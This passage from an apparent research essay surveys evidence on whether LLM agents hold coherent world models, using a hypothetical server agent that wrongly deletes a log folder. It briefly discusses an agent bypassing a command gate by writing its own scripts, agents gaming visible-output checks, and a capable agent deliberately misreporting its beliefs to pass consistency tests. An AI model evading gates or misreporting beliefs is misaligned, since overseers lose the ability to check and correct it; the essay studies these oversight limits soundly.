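In the first case, correcting the record changes what the agent does whenever the correction affects the best plan. If the user deletes "a copy of the logs exists" from the record, the planner returns a plan that makes a copy first. In the second case, the record may correctly list the backup as off while the agent deletes the folder anyway, perhaps because it treats old logs as rubbish. A program that compared the record with the user's beliefs would find no disagreement. If the record wrongly listed the backup as on, the explanation "I deleted the folder because the backup covers it" would match the record but might not be why the agent deleted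 it.

The wheelchair robot belongs mostly to the first kind. Its language model handles the conversation, but the software computes which actions to offer, and a blocked action stays blocked until an entry changes. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a language model writes the goal in PDDL and a planner finds the plan. Cochinescu's program also checks its store for an answer before querying the language model, so a corrected entry determines the next reply.

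Agents that merely consult a model often make poor use of it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21 percent of tasks, and its average success rate went from 47 to 48 percent. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all tasks, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Requiring agents to simulate first made average results worse still. Agents often discounted the simulation's results and became more confident in their original, mistaken view. Newer models may well do better, but the experiment shows that an accurate external model doesn't guarantee good decisions, even when the agent can query it at will.

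One reply is that records do help agents that consult them in other settings. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents made better decisions with a record of what remained uncertain than with a plain memory of what they had seen. So such records influence agents on average, but the user still can't tell from this whether the record influenced this particular command.

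A stronger reply is to let the language model choose the action but show it nothing about past events except the record. ABBEL does this with summaries the agent writes itself. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program updates the record using Bayes' rule and a written model of how the environment behaves. The paper tests this method on a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. Opening the safe door wins 10 points, and opening the other loses 100.

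After one sound, the probability that the indicated door is safe is 0.85, and opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two sounds that agree, the probability is

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

and opening the door is worth about +6.7. GPT-4o succeeded in 38 of 40 games when it saw these probabilities. When it kept track of its beliefs in words, it opened a door straight away every time and succeeded in 32.

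When the researchers stopped the program from learning from the sounds, its estimate stayed at 50–50, and GPT-4o kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games. This is what one would expect if GPT-4o's behaviour depended on the program's estimate. However, the evidence is thin. In a second, smaller set of games, the intact system succeeded only 84 percent of the time, and on a larger task, a simulated attack on a computer network, it did not score clearly better than the alternatives. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only part of the tests they had planned.

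Their theoretical guarantee also no longer holds if the language model sees the raw history. That is a serious restriction for a server agent, which has to read files and error messages.

Defenders can also use the record as a gate, where a program refuses any command the language model proposes if the record doesn't satisfy the command's preconditions. Removing "a copy of the logs exists" from the record would then block the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for proposing it. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, describe a strict version for businesses, in which agents can change the state of the system only through tools declared in a shared model. The gate works only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent that can run any script it writes may delete the folder with a command that the program doesn't recognise as a deletion.

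Without a gate or a planner, the user has to find out afterwards whether a record affected the agent's actions, and few systems allow this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that research on tracing an action back to the records that influenced it was sparse and mostly shallow. If a system doesn't store where its records came from and which ones it used, an auditor can see only what the memory contains now.

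### Who writes the model, and who translates

An explicit model requires someone to write the preconditions and effects of everything the agent might do. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina accept that this is practical only in some settings. The relevant things must be clearly defined, their basic structure must be stable, explicit rules must govern actions, the current state must be open to inspection, new kinds of things must seldom appear, and the main difficulty must lie in reasoning rather than perception. Accounting and hospital administration fit this description well, unlike driving on open roads and creative work. They also describe a working platform, Ontobox, but report no measurements of its performance.

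A server meets some of the conditions because its folders, backups and permissions are easy to list and inspect. But an agent that clears disk space may later have to diagnose a slow website, and an engineer would have to describe that task too.

The language model could write the description itself, but it makes mistakes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system that passes each draft to a checking program and a planner, then has the language model repair whatever they reject. The loop ends when the planner can use the description, whether or not it is true. If the language model wrongly writes that a backup covers the log folder, the planner will return a one-step plan to delete the folder.

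Defenders reasonably reply that the mistake is now in a file, where the user can see and correct it. The planner actually relied on it, so the original theory applies as intended.

Errors in conversation are harder to defend, because the language model can make them when translating between the user and the file. A kitchen cabinet was named "ikea_bagganas" in the wheelchair robot's database, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. In an early trial, it inferred from a green apple that a "greenish mug" was present. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on unmet preconditions from 78.8 to 92.4 percent. A mistranslated correction would be worse than a mistranslated explanation, because it could overwrite the entry for a different backup. The software can reduce this risk by showing the user the changed line before saving it, much as Moorman and colleagues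 have the robot state each update.

To limit the work, developers could write a model only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments. This seems the most promising form of the view for general agents, since it puts the effort where mistakes are serious. But everything outside the written part still depends on the agent's implicit model. For example, a rule that requires a copy before any deletion will save the logs, but it won't stop the agent from putting the copy on a public server.

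## Do language models contain a coherent model of the world?

The four views differ in how much they depend on a server agent's implicit model being a single, consistent picture of how the server works. An observer who infers the agent's beliefs from its behaviour, or reads them from its activations, needs that consistency. A developer who keeps the model in a file doesn't, and neither does a user who only holds the agent to its stated assumptions.

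Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which reliably reaches many multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The online forum post *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* argues the opposite, that a language model contains many implicit models which amount to "a bunch of fragments". There is good evidence on both sides.

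### What the theorem is about

Richens and colleagues consider environments that, like the warehouse robot's model, have transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads from one state to another. On a server, for example, a copy job over an unreliable network might produce a complete copy only 75 percent of the time. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities, each with a limited error. It resembles the list of actions and effects in a planner's file, except that the effects are uncertain.

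The agent is given goals made up of sub-goals that it has to reach in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

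### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its first action. Suppose the agent has to run the copy job four times. If it presses button A first, it succeeds if at most k of the four copies are complete; if it presses button B first, it succeeds if more than k are. The agent can't influence the network, so the best it can do is choose the button for the more likely result.

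| k | At most k copies complete | More than k copies complete | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% | B |
| 1 | 5.1% | 94.9% | B |
| 2 | 26.2% | 73.8% | B |
| 3 | 68.4% | 31.6% | A |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | A |

The best agent switches from B to A when k reaches 3. An observer can use this switch to calculate the true probability that a copy is complete, 3/4 or 0.75, without asking the agent or looking inside the network.

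An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because pressing A when k is 2 would give it a 26.2 percent chance of success and it needs at least 66.4 percent (0.9 × 73.8). But an agent with a failure rate of 0.6 could still press B when k is 3, because that gives it a 31.6 percent chance and it needs only 27.4 percent (0.4 × 68.4). The observer would then conclude that the copy job always works. Choices by less reliable agents therefore give rougher estimates, which the observer can improve by asking for more attempts.

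For a true probability p, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ, Richens and colleagues prove that

error of the estimate ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the opening choice adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. With 250 attempts, the depth is 501 and the error is at most √(0.5 / 450), or about 0.033.

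The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a backup fails on one night in a hundred, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability of failure. An agent could act as if that backup never fails and still meet the theorem's standard. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with imperfect records or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

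### Which agents it covers

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. It doesn't assume that the agent is rational or that it plans. Nor does it require success at every conceivable task, since the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals.

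Several of these assumptions fail on a server. An agent that deletes the only copy of the logs can't return to the earlier state, although a tester could restore the server from a saved image. A language-model agent also usually chooses its words partly at random, and it sees only the output of the commands it runs.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between A and B achieves at least half the best possible success without knowing anything. The error bound is also looser. In the example with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 at depth 51, and from 0.033 to about 0.046 at depth 501. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows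 that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between three complete copies in a row and five failures in a row.

The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. It holds because the agent, after its first choice, can satisfy these goals by acting at random until it reaches the right state. The agent only has to judge beforehand which result is more likely.

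However, the goals have to refer to the true state of the world, such as "a complete copy exists" rather than "the status page shows a copy." If goals refer only to what the agent can see, an agent can be perfect at them without knowing the underlying probabilities. This is a serious restriction for server agents, because developers often reward or test them on visible output. An agent trained to produce a green status page doesn't have to learn whether the copies exist.

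### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues also prove that some successful agents need no such model. They consider an agent that has to reach its goal with its next action. To choose between copying to a local disk and copying over the network, it needs to know only which works more often, so it makes the same choice whether the success rates are 90 and 60 percent or 20 and 10 percent. An observer who watched a perfect agent of this kind handle every such goal still couldn't put any useful limit on a transition probability.

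A long record of sensible individual commands is poor evidence that an agent has a world model. The evidence has to come from tasks in which several uncertain steps depend on one another.

Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and that it doesn't settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

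### Two routes to the same place

The best-known evidence against coherent models comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether models treat two histories alike when both lead to the same state and distinguish histories that lead to different states.

A version of Connect Four shows how the tests work. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only rule is that nobody may use a full column. Suppose each column holds three disks. The move sequences "1, 2" and "2, 1" both leave one disk in each of the first two columns, so a model that understands the game should allow exactly the same continuations after either. The compression test checks whether it does. The sequences "1, 1" and "2, 2" lead to different boards, where one more disk in column 1 is legal on both but two more are legal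 only after "2, 2". The distinction test checks whether the model recognizes such differences, which may appear only several moves later.

Checking only the next move can be badly misleading. A program that ignores the board and gives all seven columns equal probability would make a legal next move on more than 99 percent of boards if each column held a thousand disks. It would also pass the compression test, because it treats all histories alike, but it would fail the distinction test completely.

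Vafa and colleagues then trained networks similar to language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks through the streets.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
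|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new journeys. But when the researchers forced a random detour on 1 percent of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The network trained on random walks produced valid routes 97 percent of the time even when half its turns were detours. Even so, the map the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers.

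A probe could recover the taxi's location from the network's activations, yet the network often allowed different continuations from the same location depending on how the taxi had got there. So for anyone trying to read an agent's model from its activations, finding the current state there doesn't show that the network has a consistent model of what can happen next.

These networks were small and had learned about only one city. Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to large language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for treating different sets of clues alike when they allowed the same arrangements. Models have since become far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

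### Forcing an illegal move

A model can also look coherent because nobody has tried hard enough to find its mistakes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small networks on chess games and then wrote programs to play against them. The strongest program chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Because the program never breaks the rules, an illegal reply proves that the network hasn't fully learned them.

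All 24 networks made such errors. Networks trained on the largest collections of games chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary tests. But the program forced an illegal move in at least 97 percent of games against networks trained on ten million random games.

Networks trained on 16 million human games seemed safer. Against one of them, the program succeeded in just under 40 percent of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86 percent of those that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such a network looks reliable because it steers the game towards positions like those in its training data. Some networks also became extremely unreliable after move 150, the length of their longest training games, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

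The researchers used probes to read the board from the networks' activations, and again the probes often read it correctly when the network made an illegal move. In one set of attacks on networks trained on the largest collections, at most a fifth of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. So the network's activations usually contained enough information to rule out the illegal move it made.

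### Tests of recent language models

Chess networks with 86 million parameters are very different from the models that run agents. Two studies from 2026 test language models, but neither measures everything the theorem covers.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models' probability judgements fit together when they depend on a hidden fact. Suppose a model thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a backup is running. It also thinks that restoring a folder would work 95 percent of the time if the backup is running and 5 percent if it isn't. The overall chance should then be

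0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

If the model answers 90 percent when asked directly, its judgements contradict each other. Potash asked seven models for these numbers in separate conversations, using problems such as inferring a fault from an inspection log. On average, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, and rewording the questions didn't remove their contradictions. All seven models did well on synthetic problems that stated every probability. Their contradictions became larger in some problems where they had to interpret verbal evidence or combine several claims. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so a user who doesn't know the right answer could treat a contradiction as a warning that the model may be wrong.

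The best models' results are evidence against the idea that language models contain only fragments of a world model. But judging a short set of records consistently is easier than maintaining a consistent model of a server that changes with every command.

In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, did well in a simple grid world with keys and doors when the rules matched its expectations, but almost always failed when one hidden rule contradicted them. In one episode, it unlocked a door on its fifteenth step, saw that the door was closed but unlocked, and spent all its remaining steps trying to walk through it. In one set of tests with hidden rules, a version of the system that couldn't learn new rules succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The full system, which ran experiments and wrote down the rules they supported, succeeded 79 percent of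 the time.

Training on how an environment responds to actions can also help. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained this way kept track of a text-based environment over long sequences of actions. Their robustness depended on how much of the environment's behaviour the training covered and how closely the training matched the test.

### How both sides can be right

The taxi networks are consistent with the theorem. A network that finds the shortest route but gets lost after a detour can't reliably reach goals such as "get to the station after two wrong turns", so it isn't the kind of agent the theorem describes. The theorem also helps explain the result, because it implies that an agent whose choices don't contain an accurate model of the streets must handle some multi-step goals badly.

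Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that every realistic agent is like this to some extent. They consider agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100 percent, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which it fails more often than that. Suppose an agent does 1 percent worse than the best possible agent at a single step. On a goal that requires this step 500 times, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent, of the best possible chance.

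Lu and colleagues check an agent's model one transition at a time. They give the agent either-or goals that depend on a single transition, and certify the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with its true probability. In one demonstration, agents explored a maze of 625 cells too briefly to learn all of it. The agents took nearly optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often went round in circles when the researchers put a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

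Richens and colleagues found something similar when they tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error in the extracted model was low, and it fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. So an agent can have a model that is accurate on average but badly wrong about particular transitions.

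### What is left for reconciliation

The theorem helps somewhat when the user is mistaken and the agent is right. A user who thinks the network copy never fails could learn from a competent agent that it sometimes does, and the explanation would be true of both the agent and the server. The user could also learn this by running the copy job a few hundred times, but extracting the answer from the agent would at least show that its choices take the failures into account.

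The guarantee doesn't hold in the log folder case because the agent is mistaken. Lu and colleagues certify a transition only where the tester knows its true probability and the agent's choices fit that probability. They prove that where the agent has no certificate, its behaviour can be compatible with a false model of the environment. They also make no claims about uncertified transitions because they can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model or has planned badly with a right one. A user who wants to correct the agent needs to know which of these is true.

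The log folder also involves a different kind of mistake, since an agent might know exactly how backups work and still be wrong about whether this one was on. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, so an agent in their setting would know whether the backup was on and could be wrong only about what its actions do. Cifuentes allows hidden states, but the extraction method still recovers transition probabilities, not the agent's belief about which state the server is in now.

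Richens and colleagues do offer a version of the theorem that could reveal mistakes in the agent's model. It assumes that the agent acts almost as well as possible according to its own model, rather than that it succeeds in the real environment. The same method then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. In the copying example, an agent that wrongly put the chance of a complete copy at 25 percent would switch from B to A when k reached 1, and the observer would recover that false estimate.

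This version assumes, much as an interpretationist does, that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it. The two sides dispute whether that holds when the agent is wrong. The agent that kept walking into a closed door behaved as if it had one stable false belief, which someone might be able to correct. The taxi networks gave different directions from the same intersection depending on the route taken to it, so no single false street would explain their errors.

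### An experiment on deployed agents

Researchers could settle this for a particular agent by giving it its usual tools on a test server that they restore after every run. They would change something the agent has probably learned to expect. For example, the copy command might report success but write an incomplete file whenever the disk is more than 90 percent full. The evidence would be in the logs, as it might be on a real server.

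The researchers would give the agent several sets of maintenance tasks in which the better first action depends on how often copies are complete. They could vary the task, the wording and the commands that had led to the current state, and use each set of choices to estimate separately how likely the agent thinks a copy is to be complete. The tasks should look like ordinary requests, because an agent that recognises a probability puzzle may calculate an answer that it doesn't use in its normal work. To detect bad planning, they would repeat the tasks with the correct rule stated in the instructions. If the agent still chose badly, correcting its model would not fix the problem. Another set of tasks could vary a hidden fact, such as whether the nightly backup is running.

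If the estimates agreed on the true value, the agent would have learned the new rule. If they agreed on the same false value and also predicted what the agent did when asked to free up disk space, the agent would have a definite mistaken belief that the user could correct. If they differed between sets of tasks even though the agent planned well when given the rule, the agent would have no single belief about copying for the user to compare with their own. The user could still stop a particular deletion, but would have little reason to expect the correction to carry over to the next one.

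## Do stated, elicited and probed beliefs match each other and the agent's actions?

Even if an agent has one definite belief about its backups, the user still has to find out what it is. The user can look at the agent's written assumptions, its answers to questions or the readings of a probe. In small models these often disagree, and an agent can hold a correct belief and act against it, so the user can't simply rely on whichever source is easiest to check. Strong models do better, at least on simple decisions.

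### Measuring the mismatch

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, put a number on how badly an action fits an agent's beliefs. The belief-action gap is the value an agent loses by choosing an action other than the one best supported by the beliefs attributed to it:

gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the action taken

Both terms use the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a backup covers the log folder. It values freeing the space at 10, copying the folder first at −2, and losing the logs at −60.

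| Action | Backup exists | No backup | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −50 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 |
| Copy, then delete | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The gap is 8 − (−8) = 16 if the agent deletes the folder at once, and zero if it copies the folder first. An agent that is 99 percent sure that the backup is on expects 9.4 from deleting at once, so its gap for deleting is zero even if the backup is off. The gap measures how well an action fits the agent's beliefs, whether true or false.

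An agent also loses expected value by not knowing whether the backup exists. If it could find out before acting, it would delete when the backup exists and copy when it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. That is 1.4 more than always copying. Okcu and colleagues call this difference the value of perfect state information, and they keep it separate from the gap because even an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs loses this value.

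*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different losses can justify the same choice when the beliefs differ, so the calculation needs the agent's preferences as well as its beliefs. A large gap may therefore mean that the agent ignored its beliefs, or that the researchers misjudged what it wanted, for instance by assuming it valued the logs.

### A key, a door and a goal

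Okcu and colleagues measured the gap in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The model had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Its input at each step showed the whole grid and whether it had the key, but none of its earlier moves. It then reasoned in writing and moved up, down, left or right. The data cover 200 runs (trajectories) with 3,194 decisions.

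The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate the agent's preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that best explain an agent's choices. They took each measurement twice, once when they forced the model to move before any reasoning and once at the end of its reasoning.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
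|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe right about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe right about the door | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe finds the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe at most one square off | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Reasoning reduced the gap by 43 percent, but the probes became less accurate on grid states they hadn't seen in training. If reasoning helped by giving the agent a clearer picture of the grid, the probes should have improved. Probe errors don't explain the smaller gap either, because the gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both times. The probes may have become less accurate because the agent stopped representing its exact position at the end of its reasoning, once it had settled on a move.

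The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The estimated preferences predicted only 29 percent of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45 percent after, so part of each gap probably reflects errors in those estimates. The researchers also fitted the preferences separately for the two measurements, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

### Walking into a wall

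Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model about the grid in separate runs. For three decisions where the agent tried to walk into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers chose these cases from a small set of failures, so the cases show that the model's answers can conflict with the agent's actions, but not how often this happens.

The model's answers were more accurate than the probes. In 15 states, the model was right about every neighbouring wall, while the probes were right 73 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the direction and the timing of the reading. But the prompt shows the walls, so the model can look again when asked about one. Its answer shows that it can find the fact, not that it used the fact when it moved, so the researchers left the answers out of their calculation of the gap.

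They also tracked how decisions formed by interrupting the reasoning at many points and making the agent choose a move. On average, the preferred move changed six times before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. For 46 decisions, they asked six questions at each point, about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times in these data, and at least one answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1 percent). In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

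This is good evidence that the agent rarely changed its mind because it had noticed a wall or a key, but weaker evidence that beliefs played no part, since none of the six questions was about the route. For example, an agent could realise that a corridor leads nowhere and still give the same six answers.

### Inserted sentences and edited activations

Inserting text into the agent's reasoning strongly affected its choice of move. The researchers added a sentence claiming that, on a second look at the grid, the agent's second choice was the correct move. The agent always switched to that move when it had given its first choice a probability below 70 percent, and it switched in 62.5 percent of cases even when that probability was 95 percent or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 percent of the time.

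Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where they could predict fairly well how decided the agent was. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the whole set with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8 percent of cases. The edits may have done so little because the agent could still draw on the rest of its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the layers and kinds of edit they tried.

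Neither experiment changed the agent's beliefs about the grid. The inserted sentence contained a recommended move but no new facts, and the edits targeted the agent's choice of move. To find out whether the agent uses its belief about a wall, researchers would have to change that belief, through inserted text or an edit, and see whether the agent takes a different route.

### Three games with hidden facts

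Everything in the grid is visible, but a server agent often has to infer what it can't see. Sobotka and colleagues tested this kind of inference in three games, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the model has to work out how often its opponent plays each. In a simplified poker game, it has to infer another player's card. In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word, and each gives a one-word clue. The players who know the word try to identify the one who doesn't, while that player tries to guess the word.

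The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers on four of five hidden facts, the reverse of the result in the grid. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder readout. The difference from the grid makes sense, because a model can look up a wall when asked about it but has to work out an opponent's strategy, and these prompts required an immediate answer. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on many games labeled with the correct answers.

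Sobotka and colleagues then calculated how much the model would have earned in 1,000 matrix games by choosing the best reply to the belief the probe had decoded. It would have earned more in about 95 percent of them. The model played better than that figure suggests, because the researchers compared the single best action with the model's full probability distribution over actions. A model that gave the best action a 99 percent chance would still count as having earned less.

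Even so, the losses were large. Llama earned only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the decoded beliefs would have earned 96 percent of the rest. The models also earned less than they should have when the researchers used only their most likely action, or replaced the decoded beliefs with the models' own answers.

Part of the problem was that Llama favoured the letter A, regardless of its beliefs about the opponent. When A was the best reply, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but it gave B much less when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still favoured A. The explanation "It played A because it expected the opponent to play B" could therefore be right about what Llama expected but wrong about why it played A.

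A model can also act well without the belief that would seem to justify the action. In one version of the matrix games, the model had to use the opponent's payoffs to work out which of two types of opponent it faced. The opponent's type was hardest to decode in this version, yet Llama chose the best reply 94 percent of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded to the opponent's past moves without working out the type.

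### What a weak steering effect can show

Sobotka and colleagues also tried to change the models' beliefs directly by shifting the activations along the direction the probe had learned, for instance towards the belief that the opponent usually plays A. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it makes when it actually faces such an opponent. In the matrix games, this happened in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

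A critic could say that the probe found only part of a richer representation, and that the model acted on the rest. A weak steering effect would then show that the probe poorly matched what drove the choice, not that the model used its beliefs badly. Sobotka and colleagues reply that even then the model would be using its beliefs badly. Later layers can read the accurate information directly, and in the matrix games the model only has to compare two expected payoffs, using numbers in the prompt. If whatever governs the action leaves that information out, the model has still failed to act on it. They add that their payoff calculation doesn't involve editing activations, so it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the steering.

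This reply is convincing as a defense of their claim that the models waste information, but for model reconciliation it matters which account is right. If the action came from a different representation, the agent wasn't relying on what the probe read, and it would be false to present that reading as the agent's reason. If the agent had the belief and used it badly, the reading is true of the agent but doesn't explain what it did. The user can't tell from a weak steering effect which of these happened.

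### Checking a reported belief against decisions

Users without access to activations can still test whether reported beliefs fit decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this without knowing the agent's preferences. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease. In a separate conversation about the same patient, they ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They know the true diagnosis and check two things.

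One question is whether a model's decisions contain information about the patient that its reported probability lacks. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of disease for each of 200 patients, then diagnoses the disease in half of them and rules it out in the rest. If 30 percent of each group turn out to be ill, the decisions add no information to the report. If 45 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second are ill, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out.

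The other condition is that decisions shift consistently, as the reported probability rises, towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent with exactly the reported beliefs would have produced the same data. "Nearly rational" allows for some randomness and for any fixed set of preferences over outcomes.

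They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first check, though often narrowly. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 to 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama. On the second check, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

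In the log folder case, researchers could run the agent on many test servers, some with a working backup. If it always reported a 90 percent chance of a backup but copied the folder mainly on servers without one, its decisions would depend on evidence missing from its reports. As Yamin and colleagues explain, passing both checks means only that the data don't rule out the reported belief, and a sufficiently capable agent could pass while deliberately misreporting.

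### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model's expectations about behaviour can also differ from what it does. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used the Trust Game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner chooses how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Gemma 2 27B played the sender as 50 invented people with different ages, personalities and political views.

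Before the simulated games, the researchers asked each model how such traits affect trust or the amount sent. They then compared its stated ranking with the ranking in its games. The median correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Explaining the game before asking didn't improve the match.

Putting a model's own stated beliefs into the role-playing prompt raised the correlation between those beliefs and the simulated behaviour from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma. When the researchers supplied altered beliefs instead, the correlation between the altered beliefs and the behaviour was between −0.14 and 0.40. These numbers are rough because some traits have very few categories. With only two, such as citizen and non-citizen,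 the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

In a second experiment, the models predicted how much they would send, up to six rounds ahead, to a partner who always returned a fixed amount if possible. Their errors generally grew the further ahead they predicted. The models are old and their beliefs were about invented people, so this is the weakest evidence here about a current agent managing a server. But it does show that a model can describe a pattern of behaviour and then fail to follow it when role-playing.

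### Why Smolin and Wilder found coherence

These results seem to clash with those of Smolin and Wilder, who found that strong models' reported probabilities predict their decisions well. Much of the difference probably comes from capability, since the weak models in Smolin and Wilder's study were also much less coherent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, often act against their own stated probabilities even when there are only two options and the prompt states the costs. In one problem, offering a student unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so a model should offer support whenever it puts the chance of dropping out above 9.1 percent. Training on worked examples that started from the model's own beliefs made the models substantially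 more coherent, often on subjects and wordings they hadn't seen in training.

Smolin and Wilder also told the models to reason before answering, whereas Sobotka and colleagues usually asked only for an action. Reasoning reduced the gap in the grid. When Sobotka and colleagues let GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason first, their preference for particular letters mostly disappeared.

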